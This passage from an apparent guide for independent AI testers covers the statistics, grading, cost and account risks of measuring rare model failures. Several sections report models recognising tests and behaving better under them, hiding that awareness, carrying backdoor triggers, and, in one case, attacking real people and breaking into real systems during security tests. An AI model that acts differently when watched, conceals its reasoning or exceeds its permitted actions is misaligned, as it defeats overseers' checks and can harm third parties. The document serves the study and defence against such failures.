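Repeats are also a good use of queries when the claim is about one prompt, such as a weapons request that a user might script thousands of times. Showing that its elicitation probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 repeats without a failure. Repeats are also useful for a fixed benchmark, where the goal is to measure the model's score on those tasks only. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, considered 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each and a budget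 for only 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and a random 220 twice. One run gives an exact score for a task if its result never varies, but it takes repeats to check whether the result varies. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this plan gave narrower intervals on average than spreading the runs at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

The analysis has to account for how queries are split between new questions and repeated answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns against pooling answers as if they were independent, and recommends averaging within each question first. In its worked example, answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions instead would have cut it by half with the same number of answers.

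A sensible plan for most outsiders is to send each prompt once and repeat only those that fail. Twenty repeats of a failed prompt give a first estimate of its failure rate, r, which helps others judge whether they can expect to reproduce the failure. These extra runs don't belong in the failure count because they repeat only prompts that have already failed.

### What more samples cannot fix

Some failures have triggers that the prompt distribution doesn't contain. For example, a model might have a backdoor, a response that training has tied to a particular phrase. If the trigger is a random string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a test that puts a different random string in each of 300,000 prompts has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of including it. Triggers can also be ordinary things, such as a new tool or a date after the test ran. Williams and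 colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only failures that occur on the conversations it reuses, and that old conversations may never reveal risks from a model's new abilities. The ceiling from such a test can be correct for its own prompt distribution, but it doesn't limit how often the model fails for someone who knows the trigger.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the runs as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real traffic. It mostly cited the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

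In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so only the samples it doesn't recognise count. If it recognises 98.9% of 300,000 failure-free samples, only 3,300 count, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. If it recognises all of them, none count. The real loss is probably smaller, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 27% of runs on tests for scheming (covertly pursuing unauthorised aims) and in 1.2% of runs on tests for cheating.

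However, a model's failure to mention being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. A tester who searches replies for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases in which the model recognized the test.

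Developers can inspect a model's internal states. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review those states during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a grader concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company reports almost nothing about the direction or size of the change in behaviour. A tester would need that information to adjust a ceiling, and outsiders have no way to measure it.

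A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a finding of failure much less than a finding of no failure. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such failures as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

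To keep a model from recognizing a test, an outsider's best precaution is to use prompts that look like real use. When Williams and colleagues regenerated replies to real conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the results as tests, about the same as for real traffic. Sending many prompts need not reveal the test either, because a model that receives them as separate API requests processes each one without access to the others.

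A closed model may change before a long test finishes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of graders, left out closed models partly because developers often update or withdraw them without notice. Suppose a test runs at 10,000 samples a day for 30 days, and the developer replaces the model after day 20. If every sample is clean, the ceiling on the failure rate is 1 in 67,000 for the old version and only 1 in 33,000 for the version people now use. Pooling all 300,000 samples gives a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, but that figure applies to a mixture of the two versions, which nobody uses.

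A model's failure rates can change even when its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one ChatGPT release than between one release and the next. Changes in OpenAI's standing instructions to the model may explain some of this, and changes in what users asked may explain more. A tester can request a dated version of the model where the API offers one, record the version named in each reply, and send the prompts in random order so that a change in the model doesn't coincide with a change of topic. Sending the same control prompts every day helps catch large changes, including safety filters that pass a request to another model, but it won't catch a rise in the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

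### When false alarms outnumber failures

A run of 300,000 replies is too many to read by hand, so a model usually grades them. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, the run will produce about 3 real failures and 300 false alarms. Reporting every flagged reply as a failure would overstate the rate about a hundredfold.

The usual statistical remedy dates from 1978 and uses two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. The flagged share combines real failures that the grader caught with harmless replies that it wrongly flagged:

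flagged share = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Solving for the failure rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the run should produce about 303 flags, which the formula converts to the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. But the number of flags varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 17. About 43% of such runs will produce fewer than 300 flags, which makes the corrected failure rate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced the same problem when correcting counts from a classifier with a specificity of 96.8%. The study set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2% of cases,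 so a zero there means only that the signal was smaller than the grader's error.

Even when the number of flags exactly matches expectations, the 95% ceiling on the corrected rate is about 1 in 8,600. A perfect grader would give the same ceiling after 26,000 clean samples. The ceiling calculation also assumes that the tester knows the grader's specificity exactly. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 with a standard error of 1 in 100,000 would take about ten million human-labeled harmless replies.

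The correction works much better for common failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing which replies people should label to narrow it. When the grader is weak, the denominator of the formula is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the estimate unstable and can widen the interval sharply.

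A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be optimistic. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's grades with a human annotator's. When the agents had no memory to use, the grader caught 79 of 83 unsafe replies but also flagged 35 of 772 safe ones (4.5%). On replies that used memory, it flagged 112 of 678 safe ones (16.5%). Even the lower rate would produce about 13,600 false alarms in a run of 300,000 samples. The difference also complicates the correction, because a specificity measured on one kind of reply would have been badly wrong for the other.

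*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports worse results for replies to jailbreaks. The study compared four graders with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. It collected labels only for replies that another grader, StrongREJECT, which Angell and colleagues also used, had flagged as harmful. The sample therefore leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test, so the results are weak evidence of a grader's false-alarm rate there. They do suggest that many flagged replies may be harmless. By the study's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 to be harmful, although the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped.

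Adding more graders may not help much. On some kinds of request in that study, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

For rare failures, it is usually better to have people read the flagged replies than to correct the total statistically. Reading 300 flagged replies at two minutes each takes ten hours. If the readers confirm three failures, the previous section's ceiling for three failures, adjusted for the 10% of failures that the grader misses, is about 1 in 35,000, a quarter of the Rogan-Gladen ceiling from the same samples.

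Reading 13,600 flagged replies would take people about 450 hours, so a stronger model should check them first. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms, people would have about 680 replies left to read, which would take about 23 hours. The readers need a written rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a failure. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if its instructions would not have worked. A tester who counted only workable instructions would get a lower failure rate from the same replies.

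### Failures that the grader misses

Human review of flagged replies can't find failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches a share s of real failures (its sensitivity), the chance that a sample is flagged as a real failure is s times the true failure rate. The upper bound on the failure rate after n samples with no detected failures becomes 3/(s × n), so the number of samples needed grows by a factor of 1/s. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 then takes about 316,000 clean samples at 95% sensitivity, 600,000 at 50%, and 1.5 million at 20%. When grading has several stages, their sensitivities multiply, so three stages that each catch 90% of the failures reaching them catch 73% overall.

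When failures are this rare, the tester needs to mix known failures in with the ordinary replies to measure the grader's sensitivity. Reading a random sample of unflagged replies is a poor substitute, because finding no failures in 1,000 would show only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 unflagged replies are failures. If the grader catches all of 20 known failures, its sensitivity is at least 86% at 95% confidence. To show that it is at least 95%, the grader would have to catch all of 59. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, used manually identified examples in this way to check a monitor that detects cheating, after revising the monitor several times to reduce false positives. It still reports its counts as lower bounds. Sensitivity measured this way may be too high, because failures that someone has already found may be unusually easy to spot.

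Sensitivity varies with the grader and the subject. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that three of its grader models, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. Fanar's ratio of misses to false alarms ranged from about 5 to 1 to 20 to 1, depending on the instructions. Another model raised false alarms more often than it missed violations. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence. A sensitivity measured on violent content therefore shouldn't be used in a test of financial advice.

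Refusals by the grader are easy to overlook. In *UDHRBench*, one grader's safety filter blocked it from grading some replies, disproportionately those that violated human rights. Software that treats a missing grade as a pass would miss these failures, so a human should review the ungraded replies.

Failures can also go unreported after the grader has recorded them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined their own company's system for checking an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, the final check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the contents of the basket, and the grader filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its instructions had no suitable category.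 The final check relied only on breakdowns and a few fixed rules, and did not use the grader's scores.

If a grading system never flags a failure, no formula can recover the failure rate from its results. Testers therefore have to run known examples of the failure through the whole grading process, from the raw reply to the final count.

The first stage of a large screening needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, which it came across while preparing material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet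 access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first stage flagged. The new search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is reassuring, but it is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%.

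## What the test costs and how long rate limits make it take

Once a tester has settled the number of samples, the prompts and the grading, the cost follows from a short formula:

cost = n × (T_in × P_in + T_out × P_out + G) + F × H

Here n is the number of samples, T_in and T_out are the average numbers of tokens in a prompt and a reply, and P_in and P_out are the prices per token. G is the cost of grading one reply, F is the number of flagged replies that people read, and H is the cost of reading one.

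Developers quote prices per million tokens and charge several times more for output than for input. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 500-token prompt costs 0.4 cents and a 1,000-token reply costs 4 cents, so each sample costs 4.4 cents. As explained earlier, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 299,600 samples without a failure, which cost about $13,200. The test would cost the same on GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI's *Compare models* listed the same prices on 4 December 2026.

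The token counts are the least reliable part of such an estimate. A tester can measure them in a small pilot, but a few very long replies can shift the average. If 1 reply in 100 runs to 50,000 tokens, those replies add about 500 tokens and 2 cents to the average price per sample, and a pilot of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Counts from an older model can also be wrong for a newer one. Anthropic says its newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its earlier ones did.

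Grading can be cheap. If the grader reads the prompt, the reply and 500 tokens of instructions, then writes a 100-token verdict, grading the whole test costs about $75 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and about $6,000 with Fable 5.2. The Haiku figure uses its prices on 1 December 2026, which were $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. But if a cheap grader misses failures, the test needs more samples, which can cost more than the grader saves. Raising the grader's sensitivity from 80% to 95% reduces the number of samples needed by about 59,000, worth $2,600 at Fable's prices.

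Human review can cost more than everything else. At $50 an hour and two minutes per reply, reading 300 flagged replies costs $500, but reading the 13,600 false alarms from a poor grader costs about $22,700.

### Reasoning and agent runs

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers bill it as output. If Fable 5.2 writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each 1,000-token reply, a sample costs 44 cents instead of 4.4 cents, and the test costs about $133,000. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI let GPT-6.2 Astra produce up to 128,000 output tokens per request, and a request that used them all would cost $5.12.

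Testers can often choose how much the model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the previous version as of 24 October 2026, lists five levels of effort from "low" to "max". A lower level saves money, but the result applies only to the model at that level. To make a claim about ordinary use, testers have to pay for the level that ordinary users get.

Agent runs are also expensive because an agent calls the model once per step, and each call normally includes everything so far, so the tester pays for the early steps repeatedly. Take a run that starts with a 500-token prompt and has 20 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens of model output. The tester pays for 20,000 output tokens and 200,000 input tokens. At Fable's prices that comes to $2.40, about 55 times the price of a single reply. Doubling the run to 40 steps raises the price to $8.00. Real runs also include tool results, which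 add further to the input.

Tools and hosted computers cost extra. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 web searches and $0.08 per hour for running an agent on its managed service. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed the same price for searches on 21 September 2026, and between $0.03 and $1.92 for 20 minutes on a hosted computer, depending on its memory. These charges are small compared with the cost of tokens unless the agent searches constantly or needs a large machine.

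### What batches and caching save

Both companies charge half price for requests that don't need an immediate reply. The tester uploads a file of prompts and collects the replies later, usually within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Batch API* lists evaluations first among the service's uses. On 1 December 2026, Fable 5.2's batch prices were $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, which lowers the cost of the 299,600 samples to about $6,600.

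The batch discount suits single replies, where no prompt depends on an earlier answer. An agent can't take its second step until it gets the response to its first. A tester could advance thousands of runs together, one step per batch, but if each batch took a day, 20 steps would take 20 days. Anthropic offers no batch discount on its managed agent service.

Caching saves more for agents. The API keeps a processed copy of text it has already read and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens to store Fable 5.2's input for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back, a fortieth of the normal input price. The 20-step run then costs about $1.03 instead of $2.40, and the 40-step run about $2.15 instead of $8.00. Most of the remaining cost is for output, which caching doesn't make cheaper. The copy expires if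 a tool takes more than five minutes to respond. Storing it for an hour costs $16 per million tokens.

Caching saves little on short chat prompts, because input makes up only 0.4 of the 4.4 cents each sample costs. It becomes worthwhile when every prompt begins with the same long instructions, such as when a tester imitates a company's customer-service bot. Instructions of 10,000 tokens raise the price of a sample from 4.4 to 12.4 cents without caching, but only to about 4.6 cents with it. Anthropic lets customers combine caching with the batch discount.

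### How the limits work

Rate limits restrict how fast a test can run, even with a large budget. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and the API refuses further requests once any one is reached. Which cap slows a test most depends on the test. On 25 November 2026, Anthropic's lowest standard tier, called Start, allowed 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for "Claude Fable 5.x". The 299,600 chat samples would take 75 minutes under the request cap alone, 5 hours under the input cap alone and 50 hours under the output cap alone.

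Anthropic's own note on that entry names only Fable 5 and 5.1, so these figures assume that Fable 5.2 gets the same limits.

Long shared instructions can change which cap determines how long the test takes. With 10,000 extra tokens in every prompt, the input cap alone would make the test take about 105 hours. If the tester caches the instructions, it takes 50 hours again, because Anthropic doesn't count text read from the cache towards the input cap.

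Anthropic enforces these caps with a token bucket. The account's allowance refills continuously up to a maximum, instead of returning in full at the start of each minute. At 100,000 output tokens a minute, it refills at about 1,700 a second, or fewer than two 1,000-token replies. A tester who sends thousands of requests at once will get errors even if the total for the minute is within the limit. The testing software should spread requests out and, after an error, wait for the time given in the API's response.

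OpenAI counts each request as the larger of the maximum reply length the tester has set and an estimate based on the length of the prompt, according to its rate-limit guide as of 5 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's lowest paid tier, Build, allowed 1 million tokens a minute on 4 December. If the tester leaves the maximum at 128,000 tokens, the limit allows about 8 requests a minute, and the test takes 27 days. With a maximum of 2,000 tokens, the same test takes 10 hours. But a low maximum cuts off long replies, so the tester misses any failure that would have come after the cut. Anthropic counts only the tokens the model actually produces, so the maximum doesn't affect speed under its limits.

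OpenAI also limits how fast traffic may grow. It advises customers who send more than 1 million input tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and it may refuse requests if traffic grows faster, even when they are within the other limits. This hardly slows a chat test. A tester who starts at 1 million input tokens a minute and follows the advice could send all 299,600 prompts in a little over an hour, if the account's limits are high enough.

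Creating more API keys doesn't raise the limits. Anthropic applies them to the whole organisation, so a colleague's project at the same university may use up the allowance. It also applies a single limit to Fable 5 and 5.1 together, so comparing them takes twice as long as testing one. OpenAI sets limits for organisations and for projects within them, and some of its model families share one allowance. Google limits requests and tokens separately for each project, but applies its monthly spend cap to the whole billing account.

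Batches have their own limits. Anthropic limits the number of requests waiting in the queue. On 25 November 2026, it allowed 200,000 on the Start tier, 300,000 on Build and 500,000 on Scale. The example test just fits into Build's queue. OpenAI limits the number of input tokens waiting instead. On 24 October 2026, the queue for GPT-6 Astra held 3 million tokens on the Build tier, or 6,000 prompts of 500 tokens. A tester would have to fill it 50 times to run the example test, which could take 50 days if every batch needed the full 24 hours. The next tier, Launch, allowed 200 million tokens, enough for the whole test at once.

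A batch can also expire before all its requests are done. Anthropic's *Batch processing* warns that high demand may slow the work and cause more requests to expire after 24 hours. OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* says that when a batch expires, the company cancels the unfinished requests but returns and charges for the finished ones. The tester has to record expired requests as missing, not as free of the failure. If long replies are more likely both to expire and to contain the failure, the finished requests will make the model look safer than it is.

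### Spend caps and the 26-month test

For a new customer, the monthly spend cap can delay a test far more than the rate limit. On 25 November 2026, Anthropic capped spending at $500 a month on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. A tester on Start would reach the $500 cap on Fable 5.2 in under two hours. The API would then reject all requests, including automatic retries, until the first day of the next month.

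The table shows how long the 299,600 chat samples would take if the tester used each month's allowance as soon as it became available.

| Anthropic tier, 25 November 2026 | Output tokens a minute, Fable 5.x | Time under rate limits alone | Time with the spend cap, standard price | Time with the spend cap, batch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start ($500 a month) | 100,000 | 50 hours | 26 months | 13 months |
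| Build ($1,000 a month) | 300,000 | 17 hours | 13 months | 6 months |
| Scale ($200,000 a month) | 800,000 | 6 hours | 6 hours | About a day |

A test that ran for 26 months would probably still be running when the model was retired. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the account never leaves the Start tier. Anthropic assigns tiers automatically, based on the account's usage history and standing. Its article *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* explains that deposits don't move customers to a higher tier, but that customers can ask for higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones. A tester who reaches the cap every month can therefore ask, but it is harder to predict whether Anthropic will agree, and how quickly. An account with little history may also start in an Evaluation tier, which has lower limits than the Start tier.

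At OpenAI, buying credit does raise the tier. Dodo Payments' *OpenAI Billing Explained*, which quotes prices as of October 2026, puts the thresholds at $5 in total purchases for Build, $100 for Launch and $500 for Grow. Anyone who pays for the example test will pass all three. The monthly usage limit that OpenAI assigns to each organisation could still stop the test. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* advises customers to look up their own limit and not to assume that every account has the same one, so an outsider can't calculate the delay in advance the way they can for Anthropic.

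As of 27 July 2026, Google capped spending on the Gemini API both per month and over any ten minutes. Tier 1 allowed $250 a month and $10 per ten minutes, and Tier 2 allowed $2,000 and $200. Tier 3 kept the $200 limit but raised the monthly cap to at least $20,000. A $13,200 test would take more than four years on Tier 1, about six months on Tier 2 and at least 11 hours on Tier 3. A customer reaches Tier 3 after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days from the first payment, so a new customer with enough money could finish in little more than a month. Google warns that it may refuse an upgrade in rare cases.

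A company may offer its models through more than one service, and the rate limits can differ. Google Cloud sets tiers by an organisation's spending over the past 30 days, and applies its throughput threshold to each model separately. A university that already buys a lot of computing from Google Cloud may start with much higher limits than a researcher with a new Gemini account.

Failed requests use up allowances too. OpenAI counts them towards its per-minute limit, and Google's *Billing* says that certain failed requests cost nothing but still count against the quota. Software that keeps resending rejected requests can therefore slow down the test.

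### What $1,000 can rule out

Many independent testers start with a fixed budget and want to know what claim it can support. Dividing the budget by the cost per sample gives the number of samples, n. If none of them shows a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The table uses Fable 5.2's prices on 1 December 2026 and excludes the cost of grading and human review.

| Kind of sample | Cost per sample | Samples for $1,000 | Failure rate ruled out | Cost of ruling out 1 in 100,000 |
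|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | $0.044 | 22,700 | 1 in 7,600 | $13,200 |
| Chat reply, batch price | $0.022 | 45,500 | 1 in 15,200 | $6,600 |
| Chat reply with 10,000 reasoning tokens | $0.444 | 2,250 | 1 in 750 | $133,000 |
| 20-step agent run with caching | $1.03 | 970 | 1 in 320 | $309,000 |
| 20-step agent run without caching | $2.40 | 416 | 1 in 140 | $719,000 |

For chat replies, $1,000 pays for a meaningful test of a moderately rare failure. With agents, the same amount is too little to rule out one failure in a few hundred runs. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for uncached agent runs would take 120 years on Anthropic's Start tier. Even under the Scale tier's $200,000 cap, it would take parts of four calendar months.

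Smaller models are much cheaper to test. Haiku 5.5 would produce the 299,600 chat replies for about $165, less than it would cost to have people read the flagged ones. The result would apply only to Haiku, but a tester could use such a run to find mistakes in the prompts, the grader and the software before paying for Fable.

Research credits can reduce what a tester pays, and Anthropic mentions possible discounts for academics. Credits don't necessarily raise rate limits, so a tester who receives them should ask for a higher limit at the same time.

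### What real evaluations have cost

The cost of the invented 20-step run is close to what testers have paid in practice. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (29 April 2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents on standard tasks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or about $1.84 per run. The project wanted to measure ability, not rare failures, but its budget shows how little $40,000 can rule out. The runs covered nine models on nine benchmarks, or about 268 runs for each combination. If some unwanted behaviour had appeared in none of those 268 runs, the ceiling on its rate for that combination would have been about 1 in 90.

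Costs vary widely around the average. On a benchmark of 300 web tasks, one agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and got 40% of them right, while another built on GPT-5 cost $171 and got 42%. Part of the difference came from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and decides what text it sees at each step. To estimate the cost of agent runs, a tester therefore has to try the actual scaffold as well as check the model's price list. Switching to a cheaper scaffold would pay for more runs, but it may also change the failure rate.

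Longer tasks cost too much per sample for the methods described so far. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. PaperBench reports a cost of about $400 per paper with OpenAI's o1 model, plus $66 for grading by the smaller o3-mini. At that price, $1,000 buys two samples, and two samples without a failure rule out only failure rates above 78%. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, twice as much as the work being graded. Grading can therefore take a much larger share of the cost in an agent test than in a chat test.

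The article also describes methods that make benchmarks 100 to 200 times cheaper by keeping only a few well-chosen questions, which are often enough to rank models by average performance. These methods don't help show that a failure is rare, because a model can keep its rank on 100 questions and still fail on one of the thousands left out. For agents, the article reports that benchmarks become only 2 to 3.5 times cheaper, even for ranking.

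### Cheaper tokens, longer runs

Prices per token have fallen sharply for models of a given ability, but someone testing a company's newest model has to pay that model's price. The table applies OpenAI's list prices to the example of 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The first four models' prices are from 21 September 2026, and the last is from 4 December.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Cost of 299,600 samples |
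|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | $30 and $60 | $22,500 |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 and $10 | $3,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 and $30 | $9,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $16,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | $13,200 |

Testing GPT-6.2 Astra therefore costs about four times as much as testing GPT-5, before counting any difference in how long they reason. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) dates the latest price change, a cut, to 17 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same reduction from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40.

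Grading costs have fallen much more, because testers can choose any model that grades well enough. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* on 22 September 2026 that GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, at most half its predecessor's price. Grading the example test with Luna costs about $75. At GPT-4's list price, it would have cost nearly $20,000, more than the samples now cost.

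For agents, longer runs can easily cancel out a price cut. The uncached 20-step run cost $3.00 at Fable 5.1's prices and costs $2.40 at Fable 5.2's, but if the newer model works for 40 steps, the run costs $8.00. Efficiency gains can also lower the cost of a run. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

The tasks seem to be growing faster than that. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for engineering work that lasts days and may involve more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of the task. If one such run produced only a million output tokens, the output alone would cost $40. A budget of $1,000 would then pay for at most 25 runs, and if none of them failed, the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

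## How account enforcement and safety filters cut testing short

A tester who can pay for 300,000 samples and wait out the rate limits may still lose the account before finishing the test. Developers monitor their traffic for misuse, and a test for rare harmful behaviour resembles misuse because a program sends many similar prompts, often on forbidden subjects, for hours or days. Measuring how often a model answers a weapons request, for example, produces nearly the same traffic as scripting that request thousands of times in the hope of an answer.

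Some tests look much less like misuse. Prompts from a public chat log mostly resemble ordinary use, and a tester can look for calculator hacking without mentioning anything forbidden. Repeating Angell and colleagues' study on a closed model, however, would send millions of harmful requests through the developer's misuse monitoring.

### What the rules allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from intentionally bypassing the company's guardrails without prior authorisation. This includes instructing a model to produce harmful outputs, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model will read). The wording could also cover a plain request for something harmful, so a tester who sends thousands of StrongREJECT prompts without permission depends on Anthropic reading the rule narrowly.

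The policy also forbids coordinating several accounts to get around guardrails, and using another account, old or new, to return after a ban. A suspension therefore ends the test unless Anthropic reverses it.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the current version took effect on 12 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared it with the previous version and found that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation, but may now act if it suspects one, though it has added warnings and limits to the possible responses. This change matters to testers because their traffic can look suspicious even when it breaks no rule. However, Anthropic now states that running into an automatic block does not in itself indicate a violation.

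Some research is exempt. Security researchers may test systems that they own or have permission to test. A new rule against sustained cruelty towards Claude exempts model testing (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*). The section on weapons has no such exemption. Customers whose legitimate work keeps triggering the filters can apply to a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, but the policy names no similar program for people who want to measure deception or hateful content.

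*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney also prohibited much of what red-teamers do, including jailbreaks.

Researchers who reach models through an intermediary must also follow its rules. OpenRouter sells access to many developers' models through one API. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* forbids adversarial testing without prior approval, on the grounds that most developers' terms do not support it. Applicants must describe the research, models, techniques and timeline. A decision generally takes five business days, and approval is not guaranteed. A researcher who tests one model without approval could be banned from the platform and lose access to every model on it.

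### Why volume attracts attention

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but object when competitors do it covertly. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a test that draws 300,000 samples from one account would involve about 450 times as many.

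According to AI News, these campaigns differed from normal use in the volume, structure and focus of their prompts. A test for rare failures would differ in the same ways. Anthropic also used network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to attribute the campaigns, and a researcher with one account in their own name differs from someone hiding behind thousands of false ones. But outsiders can't tell how much that difference affects automated monitoring.

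Developers tightened their defences during 2026. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) described distillers working through APIs, cloud providers and intermediaries, so intermediaries also have a reason to watch large customers. A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported a reduction of around 90% to 99% in harvested data.

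OpenAI has banned thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, often as whole networks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's announcement. The article infers that exposing one account can get linked accounts banned too. If so, wrongly flagging one member of a research group could stop the others' work. Google has begun banning accounts it suspects of distilling Gemini 4, but the evidence is weaker because Faisal's *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (2026) relays a report by The Information that relies on unnamed sources.

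These measures also affect testers who keep their accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. OpenAI shows API customers only a summary of its models' reasoning, perhaps because the full reasoning is more useful for training other models. In OpenAI's experiments, as 新智元 describes them, copies of one student model trained on full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than copies trained on summaries and final answers.

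A tester looking for concealment needs the model's reasoning as well as its reply, because the reply may show no sign of it. If half of the failures are visible only in reasoning that the developer withholds, the grader's sensitivity is at most 50%, and the test needs at least twice as many samples.

The ban on training can also affect grading. Anthropic requires prior authorisation to train any AI model on Claude's outputs. Read literally, this rule covers a small grader that a university trains on Claude's replies to make the test cheaper, even though the grader would never compete with Claude.

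### Bans, appeals and known cases

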